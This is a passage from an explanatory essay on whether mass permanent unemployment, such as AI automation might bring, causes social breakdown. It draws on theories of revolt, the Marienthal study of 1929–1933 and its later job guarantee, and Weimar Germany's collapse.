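# Mass Permanent Unemployment and Social Breakdown: What Historical Cases Suggest

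## The question, and how joblessness and breakdown are measured

Mass unemployment has come and gone many times since wages became the usual way to make a living. Mass permanent unemployment would leave a large share of adults without work or any realistic prospect of finding it. People have long feared that those with no place in the economy will eventually bring down the society around them. How large would such a population have to be for that to happen, and is size the deciding factor? AI has revived the question because some of the people who build it expect machines to do most paid work, including office and professional jobs.

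A displaced population consists of people who have lost their jobs and have not found work elsewhere in the economy. The permanently unemployable are a narrower group, whom no employer would ever hire at a wage they could live on. A miner who loses his pit job at fifty and finds work driving a van at fifty-two was displaced for two years but never unemployable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses "displaced" more loosely, counting anyone aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant closed or moved, the work ran short or the employer abolished the post, whether or not that person has since found another job.

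### The argument as a chain

The argument that mass permanent unemployment causes social breakdown has five steps. First, people lose their jobs and cannot find others. Second, they lose income and standing. Third, their sense of grievance grows. Fourth, they act together. Fifth, institutions such as the police, political parties and the treasury cannot cope.

Any of these steps can fail. Employers may find new uses for people, as they did after earlier waves of mechanisation. Transfers (money or goods the state gives people without work, such as benefits, pensions and grants) can replace much of a lost wage, though they probably do less to restore lost standing. People who have lost both may blame themselves, or just grow tired. Angry people may have no organisation to join, and a government can pay off, repress or give way to the movements that do form. If each step held in four cases out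 of five, independently of the others, the whole sequence would happen in about one case in three. But the steps are not independent, and the full sequence is more likely than this arithmetic suggests, because the slump that angers people also shrinks the tax revenue that pays for police and benefits.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to split the opinions of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, into separate premises, and then looked for where optimists and pessimists diverged. On employment, 48% of the root disagreements were about forecasts, 38% were about cause and effect, and present facts and values accounted for about 7% each. The main disagreement, "continuity versus rupture", was over whether the history of machines creating new jobs as they destroyed old ones is still a guide. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,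 and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they differed over whether displacement corrects itself without deliberate policy and how much the transition would harm social stability. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and only 120 of their conclusions concerned jobs. Still, history has some bearing on disagreements about cause and effect.

### Counting people without work

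The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* sets out the American rules, which resemble those of most rich countries. Each month interviewers contact about 60,000 households. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed. A person counts as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks, and are available to start. Everyone else counts as inactive, including pensioners, students, carers, many disabled people, and people who want a job but have given up looking.

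The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force, meaning people working or looking for work, that is unemployed. The employment rate is the share of all adults who have work. The broad unemployment rate counts people who want work but have stopped looking as well as the unemployed. Iowa State University's *Why aren't citizens who have given up looking for work not included* gives one official version of this rate as (U + MA) / (L + MA), where U is the unemployed, L is the labour force and MA is the "marginally attached", who want a job, are available, and have looked in the past year but not in the past month.

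If 60 of 100 adults work, 5 look for work and 35 are inactive and want no job, the unemployment rate is 5/65, or 7.7%. If 20 of the workers then lose their jobs and ten of those 20 stop looking, 40 people have work, 15 are looking and 45 are inactive. The unemployment rate rises to 15/55, or 27.3%, and the share of adults at work falls from 60% to 40%. The table covers cases in which different numbers of the 20 keep looking, and one in which nobody loses a job but five inactive people start looking.

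| | At work | Looking | Inactive | Unemployment rate | Broad rate | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 5 | 35 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 60% |
| 20 lose jobs, all keep looking | 40 | 25 | 35 | 38.5% | 38.5% | 40% |
| 20 lose jobs, ten stop looking | 40 | 15 | 45 | 27.3% | 38.5% | 40% |
| 20 lose jobs, all stop looking | 40 | 5 | 55 | 11.1% | 38.5% | 40% |
| No jobs lost, five start looking | 60 | 10 | 30 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 60% |

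A town that has lost a third of its jobs can therefore have a lower unemployment rate (11.1%) than a town that has lost none (14.3%). The broad rate reflects the job losses better, but only for a while, because under the American definition a person stops being marginally attached after a year without a job search. If the ten who gave up in the original example have still not looked a year later, the broad rate drops from 38.5% to 27.3%, even though nobody has found work.

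The American figures for November 2026 showed a similar ambiguity. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the fall to people leaving the labour force, which lost 178,000 in the month and a million over the year. That need not mean a million discouraged workers. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who saw an economy at or near full employment with few idle people left to hire. Another economist, Dean Baker, told Xinhua (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026) that with net immigration near zero, even slow job growth is enough to keep unemployment from rising. The employment rate was 59.3%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), so about 59 of every 100 adults had work, two or three were looking, and 38 were inactive.

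The employment rate is also flawed, because it counts a contented pensioner and a despairing, jobless steelworker the same way. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, typically fewer than one in ten people outside the US labour force say they want a job. A low employment rate may only reflect an old population or long education, but a sharp fall within a few years is much harder to explain without displacement.

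Both measures also have gaps that matter for history. A person who works one paid hour a week counts as employed. The American survey leaves out people in prisons and nursing homes, so a jobless man who goes to jail disappears from the figures. Definitions vary by country too. According to the encyclopedia entry *Discouraged Workers*, Canada requires a discouraged worker to have looked for work in the past six months, while the United States allows a year. The American monthly survey began only in 1940, so every unemployment rate for the Great Depression is an estimate based on other records.

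### Four grades of breakdown

"Collapse" can mean anything from empty clubhouses to civil war, and evidence for a mild form does not establish a severe one.

In withdrawal, the quietest outcome, people give up clubs, politics, marriage and plans, and their health declines, but public order holds. Japan's hikikomori, who shut themselves away at home for months or years, are one example. In *Professor Goldstone*, an interview with Gultasli, the American sociologist Jack Goldstone cites both hikikomori and young Chinese who "lie flat", or refuse to strive, as signs that opportunities to move up have narrowed.

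Disorder means riots, political violence or a lasting rise in crime, with the government still in place. Tilly (1978), in *From Mobilization to Revolution*, opens with a case from Suffolk in England. Poor villagers had drawn small payments from their parishes while living at home. Local landowners and clergy replaced the payments with workhouses, and for a week in August 1765 crowds went from one workhouse to the next, pulling the buildings down and making the overseers promise not to rebuild. They demanded "that the poor should be maintained as usual". Several people died at Saxmundham before soldiers dispersed the crowd, but the government in London was in no danger. In Tilly's account, a change in the terms of support set off the riots among people who had long been poor.

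Regime failure occurs when one constitutional order replaces another while the state continues to tax, police and make payments. This happened in Tunisia, where protests drove out the president in 2011 and a new constitution followed. Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, contrasts Tunisia's largely non-violent change of regime with the civil wars and counter-revolutions elsewhere in the Arab world. State failure occurs when a government can no longer tax, police or make payments. This happened in the Central African Republic in 2013, when militias seized power and most of the country was outside any government's control.

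These outcomes need not occur in order of severity. Withdrawal may even protect against disorder, because people who have left their union and party are hard to recruit for a march. A constitution can also fall by decree or by vote, without much street unrest.

### Theories of revolt

Social scientists have argued since the 1960s about what turns hardship into rebellion, and their main theories make different predictions about a large jobless population.

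In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the American political scientist Ted Robert Gurr emphasised discontent. His central idea was relative deprivation, the gap people perceive between what they believe they are rightfully entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. *Why Men Rebel Redux* (Gurr, 2011) restates the theory and adds two factors: people's beliefs about whether political action is justified and useful, and the balance between their capacity to organise and the government's capacity to repress or channel their anger. On this account, the number of jobless people matters less than what they expected. Workers who suddenly lose good jobs in a country that taught them to count on work should be the angriest. People who grew up never expecting a job should be calmer, and benefits should help by narrowing the gap. Gurr thought anger would fade only slowly as expectations sank. The 1970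 book, as quoted in reading notes at adambrown.info, describes people as quick to anger "but slow to accept their limitations".

In *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?* (1973), Charles Tilly rejected theories that treat protest and revolution as direct responses to the stress of social change. He and his collaborators had found that in France since 1830, periods of rapid urban growth tended to have less collective violence than other periods. He argued that social change mattered by altering who had the organisation and resources to contend for power. In his 1978 book, he developed this into a model in which people need shared interests, organisation, mobilisation (pooling resources for common use) and an opportunity to act. The unemployed are poorly placed by these standards because they have lost the workplace where they met, and often their union, and have no labour to withhold in a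 strike.

McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, went further, and were willing to assume that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to support a movement, provided it is well organised and has powerful backers. If so, resources can explain why movements appear in one place and not another, but discontent cannot. One of their examples is the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for the old. Elderly people did need money for doctors, but they formed lobbying groups only once a bill was before Congress and a group created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, began organising them. McCarthy and Zald also took up a problem from the economist Mancur Olson. Because a movement's gains go to everyone in the group, each member has a reason to leave the effort and expense to others, however large the group is.

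The jobless have plenty of free time but little spare money, the two resources that McCarthy and Zald emphasise. McCarthy and Zald argued that deprived groups mostly lack effective organisations until outsiders supply the means. If so, a large jobless population should stay quiet unless a party, church, union or rich patron takes up its cause, and in a general slump patrons are short of money too. Gurr's reasoning suggests that benefits calm people, but a steady income that leaves the day free is also close to ideal support for an activist. McCarthy and Zald drew mainly on left-wing organisations in the United States, and it is unclear how far their argument holds for poorer or more repressive countries.

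Looking back after forty years, Gurr accepted that research had mostly supported Tilly's claim that organisation is the immediate source of political action, but he maintained that Tilly had neglected how grievances and beliefs shape the organising. He also noted that governments which respond with reform seldom face rebellion.

Goldstone's theory of revolution treats popular anger as only one of the conditions a revolution needs. Goldstone says he was struck by how many conflicts ran at once in the great revolutions, with elites fighting the state and each other, peasants fighting landlords, and workers fighting employers. He concluded that a model had to include a vulnerable state (usually one in financial crisis), a divided elite, and a population with grievances and the means to mobilise, all present together. For his study of the English Revolution, he combined numerical proxies for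 these three conditions into one index. For the population, it used real wages, urban growth and the share of young people. The index was low and stable before the seventeenth century, peaked between 1640 and 1660, and then declined.

Goldstone's theory implies that a jobless population of almost any size should not cause a revolution while the treasury is solvent and the elite is united. Size still matters because each displaced worker reduces tax revenue and, where benefits exist, adds to government spending. Job loss among graduates and professionals would also strain the elite, since Goldstone sees trouble when more people feel entitled to high positions than there are positions to fill. Among the theory's critics, the historian Lawrence Stone dismissed the original 1991 book as wrong-headed and too sweeping, and Beissinger, in *Location and Rebellion*, questions the widespread assumption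 that weak states produce revolutions.

### The limits of past cases

Scholars tend to write about the places where unrest occurred. If forty towns each lost a third of their jobs and two of them rioted, most of the books would be about those two, and their readers could easily conclude that job loss on that scale leads to riots. Tilly warned in 1973 that concentrating on the great standard examples of revolution invites superficial answers, and he deliberately began with a failure, the Sicilian rising of 1848, which had collapsed by May 1849. Goldstone compared periods of unrest with quiet ones. He found that population grew substantially in the half century before every major revolution or rebellion he looked at between 1500 and 1900, but hardly grew in the quiet periods, roughly 1450 to 1550 and 1660 to 1760. Without the quiet periods the pattern would prove little, since population might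 have been growing all the time. Studies of joblessness seldom include a comparison like that, and their most famous cases also involved bank failures, lost wars or the end of an empire, any of which might have caused the breakdown.

A harder problem is that most people who lost work in the past expected to find it again, since slumps end and factories reopen or are replaced. That expectation could have made breakdown either less or more likely. People who believe their jobs are coming back have a reason to wait, keep searching and stay out of trouble. But in Gurr's terms they also have high expectations, and so a wide gap between what they expect and what they have, which can make them angry. Without the expectation of work, people might become resigned or lose patience. No whole country has yet lived through joblessness that its people knew to be permanent, so historians cannot say which.

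## Marienthal, Austria, 1929–1933: a village where almost everyone lost work

Around 1930 Paul Lazarsfeld, a young social psychologist in Vienna, wanted to study how workers spent their leisure time. According to Joseph Malherek's essay *Drifting Along*, published by Migrant Knowledge, he raised the idea on a Sunday walk with Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democratic Party. Bauer thought it "pretty stupid" to study leisure during mass unemployment. He suggested studying the effects of unemployment instead, in Marienthal, a textile village about twenty miles south-east of Vienna whose only large employer had closed.

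Austrian socialists were arguing at the time about whether long unemployment would make workers revolutionary or apathetic. Many Marxists expected the slump to bring revolution nearer, and the study's socialist backers hoped it would show that joblessness stirred people to revolt. Vienna's Chamber of Labour, which the Social Democrats controlled, put in a little money, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for most of the rest. The researchers, many of them socialists themselves, found apathy instead. Marie Jahoda, who wrote most of the resulting book, later held that it had settled the argument.

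### The village and its relief money

*Marienthal*, the 1933 book by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes a village with a record of militancy. Soldiers put down its first strike for higher wages in 1890, and the whole workforce joined a national textile strike in 1925. The village had a workers' library, a theatre club, a wrestling club and a clubhouse that party members had built in their spare time. Its unemployed were as likely as any jobless population to have the shared interests and organisation that Tilly thought protest required.

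The company closed the mill department by department between July 1929 and February 1930, and kept sixty men on to demolish it. One member of the workers' council refused the job because he did not want to help destroy the place where he had worked. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) gives the population as 1,500, all but eighty of them without work. For a while people passed on rumours that a Czech industrialist would restart the looms, but by the winter of 1931–32 hardly anyone believed them. Marienthal is therefore a rare case of a whole community that had largely stopped expecting its work to return.

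A worker who had been employed for at least 20 weeks in the previous year could draw unemployment relief for 20 to 30 weeks, then emergency assistance, usually at about 80% of the earlier rate, for another 22 to 52 weeks. A district commission decided how long the emergency assistance lasted, and after that the payments stopped. In January 1932, 358 of the village's 478 households were living on one of these payments, and only nine jobless households had neither.

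Those 358 households averaged 1.40 schillings a day for each adult man or equivalent (the researchers counted a woman as 0.8 of a man and a child under fourteen as 0.6). A kilo of poor flour cost 0.65 schillings. Incomes were about a quarter of normal wages, and families ran out of food before each fortnightly payment. The day before one payment, 19 of 38 schoolchildren brought dry bread or nothing for lunch, compared with two the day after. People could lose their relief for taking any paid work, and one man lost his for earning a little money playing the mouth organ.

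### How the researchers gathered their evidence

Ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in the village between December 1931 and mid-May 1932. Jahoda and colleagues decided that nobody should go there only to observe, so every researcher had a useful job. They collected some two hundred pieces of clothing in Vienna, and one of them visited a hundred families to ask what they needed most, which got her into their homes. Two doctors saw patients for free on Saturdays. Other team members ran a dressmaking course and a gymnastics class, or joined the political clubs.

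Some of the methods were manipulative. Lazarsfeld recounts that the women loved the dressmaking course and hated keeping household accounts, so the team agreed to continue the course only if the women handed over their accounts. When the researchers suspected that a family had reported worse meals than it ate, the doctor would scold the mother for neglecting her children, and she would defend herself by describing what they really ate.

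The team kept files on all 478 families and recorded 62 life histories. Eighty people filled in time sheets of how they had spent a day, and about forty families recorded their meals for a week. The team also used records from the library, the co-operative shop and the political parties. Near the end of the study, one researcher noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often, so the team hid and timed them with a stopwatch.

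The researchers had no comparison group except some schoolchildren from nearby villages. Forty years later, Lazarsfeld admitted that they had probably never had a good sampling procedure and had developed their categories of families by intuition. He resisted an English translation for years, partly because of these weaknesses.

### Fewer readers and members, the same votes

The village's institutions lost people at very different rates.

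| | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library | 1929–1931 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the *Arbeiter-Zeitung*, the party's political daily | 1927–1930 | −60% |
| Subscriptions to *Das Kleine Blatt*, a lighter socialist paper | 1927–1930 | −27% |
| Social Democratic Party members | 1927–1931 | −33% |
| German nationalist athletic club members | 1927–1931 | −52% |
| German nationalist glee club members | 1927–1931 | −62% |
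| Workers' cycling club members | 1927–1931 | no change |
| Social Democratic cremation society members | 1927–1931 | +19% |

Poverty alone does not explain why library borrowing, newspaper readership and club membership fell. The library had abolished its borrowing charge and enlarged its stock, yet its remaining readers each borrowed half as many books as before. The *Arbeiter-Zeitung* cost the unemployed four groschen a copy, while *Das Kleine Blatt* cost ten and lost far fewer readers. The clubs had cut their fees for jobless members to almost nothing. Some of the decline came from people leaving, since the mill's office staff had filled the glee club and left when the mill closed.

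The societies that kept their members gave each of them a practical benefit. The cycling club helped with the insurance that Austrian law required, and a bicycle was the only way most people could still look for work elsewhere. The cremation society spared a family the cost of a funeral. This pattern fits Olson's argument about why people leave a common cause to others. It fits less well with the idea that the jobless stay quiet because they lack organisations, since Marienthal had plenty and people were leaving them.

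Voting hardly changed. The Social Democrats took 80% in the village election of 1929, 80% in the national election of 1930 and 79% in the provincial election of 1932. The Christian Socialists fell from 17% to 15%, and the Communists and smaller parties together rose from 3% to 6%. Voting was compulsory in Austria, so turnout above 90% is weak evidence of political interest. Party meetings often ended in fist fights when the mill was running, but the worst incident of the 1932 campaign was a few torn-down posters.

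Anonymous denunciations of people who worked while drawing relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31. The commission found 6 of the earlier complaints justified and 7 of the later ones, so nearly all the increase came from false accusations. Jahoda and colleagues took this as a sign that political conflict had given way to personal spite. They may be right, but the mill was still running for most of 1928–29, so there were far fewer people on relief to denounce. Neighbours also helped one another, and officials who had known the village for years thought the balance between public spirit and selfishness had not changed.

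There was some crime, all of it petty. People took coal from the railway yard, cabbages from the fields, and cats and dogs to eat. Farmers seldom took action, and the police were lenient. A woman caught with coal paid a fine of one schilling. The authorities' leniency in effect added a little to the relief.

The young were as withdrawn as their parents. Only seven of the 37 members of the Young Socialist Workers were unemployed. When the researchers offered a pair of new trousers as the prize for an essay on "How I see my future", only 15 people entered. Apprentices wrote about their trades. A jobless man of 25 expressed the kind of revolutionary beliefs the study's backers would have welcomed. He wrote that capitalism must soon collapse and that his greatest joy would be to help establish socialism, but he said nothing about what he would do himself.

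### Resignation and income

After visiting the hundred families about clothing, the researchers sorted them by attitude. Unbroken families kept the house and children in order, made plans and kept looking for work. Resigned families also kept order, but they had no plans, had cut their wants to the bare necessities and were fairly content. Families in despair kept order too, but they had given up trying and constantly compared the present with a better past. One man in this group had written 130 job applications in his first year of unemployment without a reply, and now spent half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating. Apathetic families had let the house and children go, and the village's alcoholics were among them. In the table, "broken" covers both the despairing and the apathetic.

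| Attitude | The hundred families visited | All families, as the book estimates | Lazarsfeld's 1932 article | Average monthly income in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 16% | 23% | 14% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned | 48% | 70% | 47% | 30 schillings |
| Broken | 36% | 7% | 39% | 23 schillings |

The book and the article give very different shares of broken families. The article's shares are close to those for the hundred families, which local people had picked out as the most in need. Lazarsfeld seems to have applied these figures to the whole village. The book corrects this. The researchers later came to know the other families and concluded that the hundred had included every broken one, so 36 of the village's 478 families were broken, or about 7.5%.

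The book's shares for unbroken and resigned families are less certain. It assumes that the remaining families divided between the two groups in the same one-to-three ratio as the hundred, which splits the other 93% into 23% and 70%. Its justification is that living standards had become so uniform that needy families were close to average. But families who needed clothes less were presumably a little better off, so more of them may have been unbroken than the book estimates.

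The incomes in the table probably also come from the neediest families. Weighted by each group's share in the article, they average about 28 schillings a month per adult man or equivalent. Households on relief averaged 1.40 schillings a day by the same measure, or 42 a month, so the typical household in Marienthal had more money than even the unbroken families in the table.

Families who still made plans had roughly ten schillings a month more than those who had given up. Lack of money may well have caused families to give up, but sometimes their problems came before the poverty. One apathetic family was poor partly because the husband had never worked regularly enough to qualify for relief. The researchers thought that some of the most energetic families had already left. Sixty people had emigrated since 1930, 47 of them under forty, so the study describes those who stayed.

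People in Marienthal had lowered their expectations within about two years, although Gurr thought people were slow to do so. The Christmas presents the village's children wished for would have cost 12 schillings on average, compared with 36 for children from the surrounding villages. Of 57 adults the researchers asked about the future, only 15 had any plans, and nearly all of those 15 had done nothing to carry them out. The team arrived too late to see whether people had been angry at the start.

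### Would the calm have lasted?

Lazarsfeld thought resignation was only a phase. As a family's income fell, its members wanted less, so they did not feel the full force of their poverty. But he argued that wants could shrink only so far, and he expected "a catastrophic physical and psychic collapse" if income kept falling past that limit. Since relief fell with time, he thought he could predict this collapse from the table of attitudes and incomes, as resigned families became broken ones when their money ran out. He thought the doctors' findings supported this. In the families of the healthiest children, 38% of members still had some work, while in the families of the frailest, none did.

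This prediction rests on a comparison of different families at one moment, which is weak evidence of how a single family would change over time. The poorest families may have differed from the rest before the mill closed. Testing the prediction would have required following households as their payments ended, but the team stopped work in May 1932, when nearly all the jobless households it had counted that January were still receiving something. Jahoda went back late in 1933. In his introduction to the book, the sociologist Christian Fleck quotes her memo on the visit, in which she still wrote of "the resignation that comes with unemployment". This faintly suggests that no general collapse had followed, but she was not repeating the study.

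The researchers wrote that the decline in political hostility in Marienthal "so curiously contradicts everything that is happening in Germany", where the Nazi vote was rising along with unemployment. They suggested that the villagers were united by being in the same position, and that the Austrian temperament might also have played a part. They warned that the new local branch of the Nazi party, into which the German nationalist athletic and glee clubs were already merging, might upset the calm.

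In 1971 Lazarsfeld added another explanation. He thought it quite probable that Hitler's early movement owed part of its success to housing unemployed men in barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. On this view the German unemployed differed from those of Marienthal because the movement gave them something to do, not because they were angrier. He gave no evidence for this beyond the comparison. According to Migrant Knowledge, he concluded that "the dole is wrong" and that work programmes like those of the United States in the 1930s were a better answer.

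Austria's socialist party had encouraged the Marienthal research, but the results were awkward for it. Clavey (2019) argues in *Resiliency or Resignation* that the socialists hoped to educate a model working class before socialism arrived, and that the study undermined this programme by finding that unemployment hindered it. Others could then use the study to argue that the jobless were unreliable allies, as likely to become reactionaries as revolutionaries. The village's figures support the claim that they were unreliable better than the claim that they were reactionary, because large numbers of people left the socialist party but kept voting for it.

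By the end of 1933 Austria had an authoritarian government under Engelbert Dollfuss. In 1934 it defeated an uprising by the labour movement and banned all Social Democratic organisations. Pressure from Marienthal had played no part in the fall of the constitutional order. The Social Democrats may have been easier to defeat because they had lost members in places like Marienthal, but a study of one village cannot establish that.

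### What a job gives besides pay

Jahoda fled Austria and continued to study unemployment for the rest of her career. In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982), she distinguished a job's manifest function, providing an income, from its latent functions, the other benefits it brings whether or not people take the job to get them. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) lists five latent functions: a structure for the day, contact with people beyond the family, a part in some collective purpose, a recognised place in society, and regular activity. If Jahoda was right, a person whose transfers fully replaced the lost wage would still lack most of what the job had provided.

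Villagers in Marienthal described the mill as the centre of their social life. One man had given up cobbling for the factory because a cobbler sits all day with the same two or three people. After the mill closed, Sunday mattered less than the fortnightly payment day, and men became unpunctual and could not say how they had spent their hours. Women walked faster than men and stopped less often. The researchers concluded that women were unpaid rather than unemployed, because running the household filled their day.

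The difference between men and women is the best evidence in the study that idleness itself did harm, since husbands and wives shared the same poverty. In most other respects, the effects of idleness cannot be separated from those of poverty, because people lost their work and most of their income together, and the link between income and attitude suggests that money mattered a good deal. Housework did not fully replace factory work, since some of the women said they had enjoyed the factory, although they had worked harder there. Pensioners have no job and usually do not suffer as the unemployed do, so the latent functions must be available outside employment, at least to people whom others regard as having earned their rest.

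Fleck recounts that Jahoda had already studied one substitute in the late 1930s, a self-help scheme that Quakers had set up for unemployed miners in Wales. She reported on how the miners themselves distinguished real work from surrogate work. The scheme's leader told her that her interpretation would destroy his life's work. She held the manuscript back because he had helped to get her family out of Nazi Vienna, and it appeared about fifty years later.

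### The job guarantee of 2020–2024

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria guaranteed a job there to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants first trained for about eight weeks, then took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or, more often, a place in a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, renovation and tailoring. They earned at least the collectively agreed minimum wage, about 1,500 euros a month in 2020. Nobody had to accept a job, but everyone who was offered one after the training took it.

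Kasy and Lehner helped to design the scheme so that they could measure its effects. They paired the first 62 participants by age, sex, education, health, benefits and past unemployment, and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. In February 2021, 31 participants had therefore started their jobs while the other 31 were still waiting. They also compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns nearby, using weights fixed before the scheme began, and surveyed long-term unemployed people in three of those towns.

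Average income was 1,280 euros a month in the group that had started and 888 in the group still waiting. On a 0-to-1 index of Jahoda's latent functions plus financial strain, those who had started scored 0.68 and those waiting scored 0.57. Results for the individual components were more mixed.

| Component of the index | Waiting | Started | Gain | Chance of so large a gain if the scheme did nothing |
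|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 17% |

Money showed the largest gain, while the five latent functions rose by about 0.09 on average. Time structure, whose loss had been so striking in 1932, rose least. With 43 people answering, the gains in time structure and social interaction could have been due to chance, but answers to a separate question about social contacts clearly improved. Participants reported greater well-being, but their anxiety, depression and physical health did not measurably change. A year later they still scored 0.13 higher on the whole index than the jobless in the comparison towns, though only about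 30% of that comparison group had answered the survey.

Participants got the wage and the job together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit a cash payment of the same size would have brought. Kasy and Lehner accept this, and point to other studies in which cash alone did little for people's well-being. In February 2021, the people still waiting for a job had no more money than the unemployed in the comparison towns, but they reported more improvement in their well-being and a higher social status. They were in training and knew that a job was weeks away. This suggests that expecting work may help, though the training itself might have caused the difference.

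Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to under 1% of people of working age, a bigger fall than in any of the 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment fell by about one point, which is within the normal variation between towns. Short-term unemployment did not rise consistently, so the guaranteed jobs do not seem to have displaced other jobs or led newly unemployed people to slow their search while they waited for one. Over three and a half years, participants averaged 771 days in work, 556 of them in subsidised jobs, while their counterparts elsewhere averaged 216 days in work.

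Public spending on each participant was 1,092 euros a month, against 850 in the comparison towns. Up to the end of 2022, the extra spending was 388 euros a month and participants' extra income was 390, so they received roughly what the scheme cost. Spending fell after the first 18 months as some people moved into ordinary jobs. However, only 112 people were eligible over the scheme's life, in a town with a labour force of about 4,000 where most people had work. A job guarantee in Marienthal in 1932 would have had to find useful jobs for almost every adult and pay for them from an already empty village budget or a strained national one.

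By 1932 the villagers had become withdrawn, but the thefts and false denunciations among them fell well short of disorder. Eighty-two percent lived in households where nobody worked, and probably about one in twelve people aged fourteen or over had a job. The villagers lived on relief worth a quarter of normal wages, vegetables from the garden plots that 392 of the 478 families rented, rabbits, and parcels from charities, political parties and the closed factory.

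## Germany, 1929–1933: mass unemployment and the fall of a democracy

Germany puzzled the Marienthal researchers because unemployment and the Nazi vote were rising there together, while their own jobless villagers kept voting as they always had. It is now the most cited case for the claim that mass unemployment destroys democracies. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of unemployed rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. By then about one worker in five had no job. The table shows the Nazi vote over the same years. Its first column of figures comes from *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) and counts non-voters as well as voters.

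| Reichstag election | Nazi share of eligible voters | Nazi share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| December 1924 | 2.3% | 3% |
| September 1930 | 15% | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | 31.1% | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | 38.7% | 44% |

The Nazi vote did not consistently rise and fall with unemployment. The party made its first big gain in September 1930, when unemployment was only a little over half its later peak. Between July and November 1932 it lost about one voter in seven, although more than five million people were still out of work. Hitler was already chancellor at the March 1933 election, which his supporters tainted with violence and intimidation.

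### Unemployment insurance and rule by decree

In July 1927 the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, created a national unemployment insurance scheme. It paid between 25% and 75% of a worker's basic wage for 26 weeks, according to *Sign on a Barbershop Announcing Special Prices for the Unemployed*, a page in the online archive German History in Documents and Images. The planners allowed for no more than 700,000 unemployed at any one time (*Helene Simon, Unemployment*, in the same archive). By the winter of 1928–29, months before the Wall Street crash, two million people were already unemployed, roughly 7% of the labour force. The cost of supporting the unemployed rose from 1,164 million Reichsmarks in 1928 to 1,580 million in 1929, according to Hansard (1930), the record of the British parliament.

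The governing parties could not agree on who should pay for unemployment insurance, and in March 1930 their coalition broke up. No later cabinet before Hitler's had a majority in the Reichstag. The historian Weisbrod dates the beginning of parliamentary democracy's decline to this dispute, which began when unemployment was about a third of its later level because the insurance scheme had already run out of money.

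President Paul von Hindenburg then made Heinrich Brüning, of the Catholic Centre Party, chancellor. Article 48 of the constitution let the president issue emergency decrees without consulting the Reichstag, which could overturn them by majority vote. Within two days of taking office, Brüning told the deputies he was willing to govern this way. When they resisted, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, and the Nazis became the second-largest party in the September election that followed. Brüning and his successors continued to govern by decree, and the Reichstag met less and less often.

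Brüning tried to balance the budget by cutting public spending and raising taxes, and he did this through five of his decrees (Ettmeier, Kriwoluzky and colleagues, *Fatal Austerity*, 2025). The decree of July 1930 raised insurance contributions and made it harder to qualify for benefits. The decree of June 1931 cut benefits, the supplements for children and the "crisis support" for people whose insurance had run out, and it lengthened the wait for a first payment. Later that year the government stopped all public building work and ordered cuts in wages and civil servants' pay. For a time it also denied benefits to nearly everyone under 21.

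Franz von Papen, who replaced Brüning in June 1932, cut unemployment benefits further within two weeks. The United Press Association reported in *To Save Germany* (1932) that his government argued the insurance system would otherwise collapse. From that summer a jobless person had to pass a means test to draw insurance beyond 36 days, according to *Löhne und Arbeitsmarkt*, the labour chapter of the official statistical yearbook. In 1927 workers had earned 26 weeks of benefit as a right, compared with about six now. Adamy and Steffen (1982) calculate that the level of benefit fell by almost half, and that fewer than two-fifths of the 5.6 million registered unemployed were entitled to it in 1932. The rest depended on crisis support, poor relief from their town, or their families. Some stopped registering because they had little to gain from it, so the official count was probably too low.

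### Working out how people voted

Historians have to estimate how the unemployed voted, because the ballot was secret and there were no opinion polls. They work from the number of votes each party won in each district and census counts of the people in each occupation there. Estimating how groups voted from such totals is called ecological inference, and King and colleagues attempted it with figures for 681 districts.

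Vote totals and unemployment figures can sometimes limit the possible number of unemployed people who voted Nazi. Suppose a district has 1,000 eligible voters, 200 of them unemployed. If 900 people voted Nazi, at least 100 of the unemployed must have done so, because only 100 people did not. But if 300 people voted Nazi, anywhere from none to all of the unemployed could have been among them. The same was true of Germany as a whole in July 1932, when 31% of eligible voters chose the Nazis and about 18% of the workforce was unemployed.

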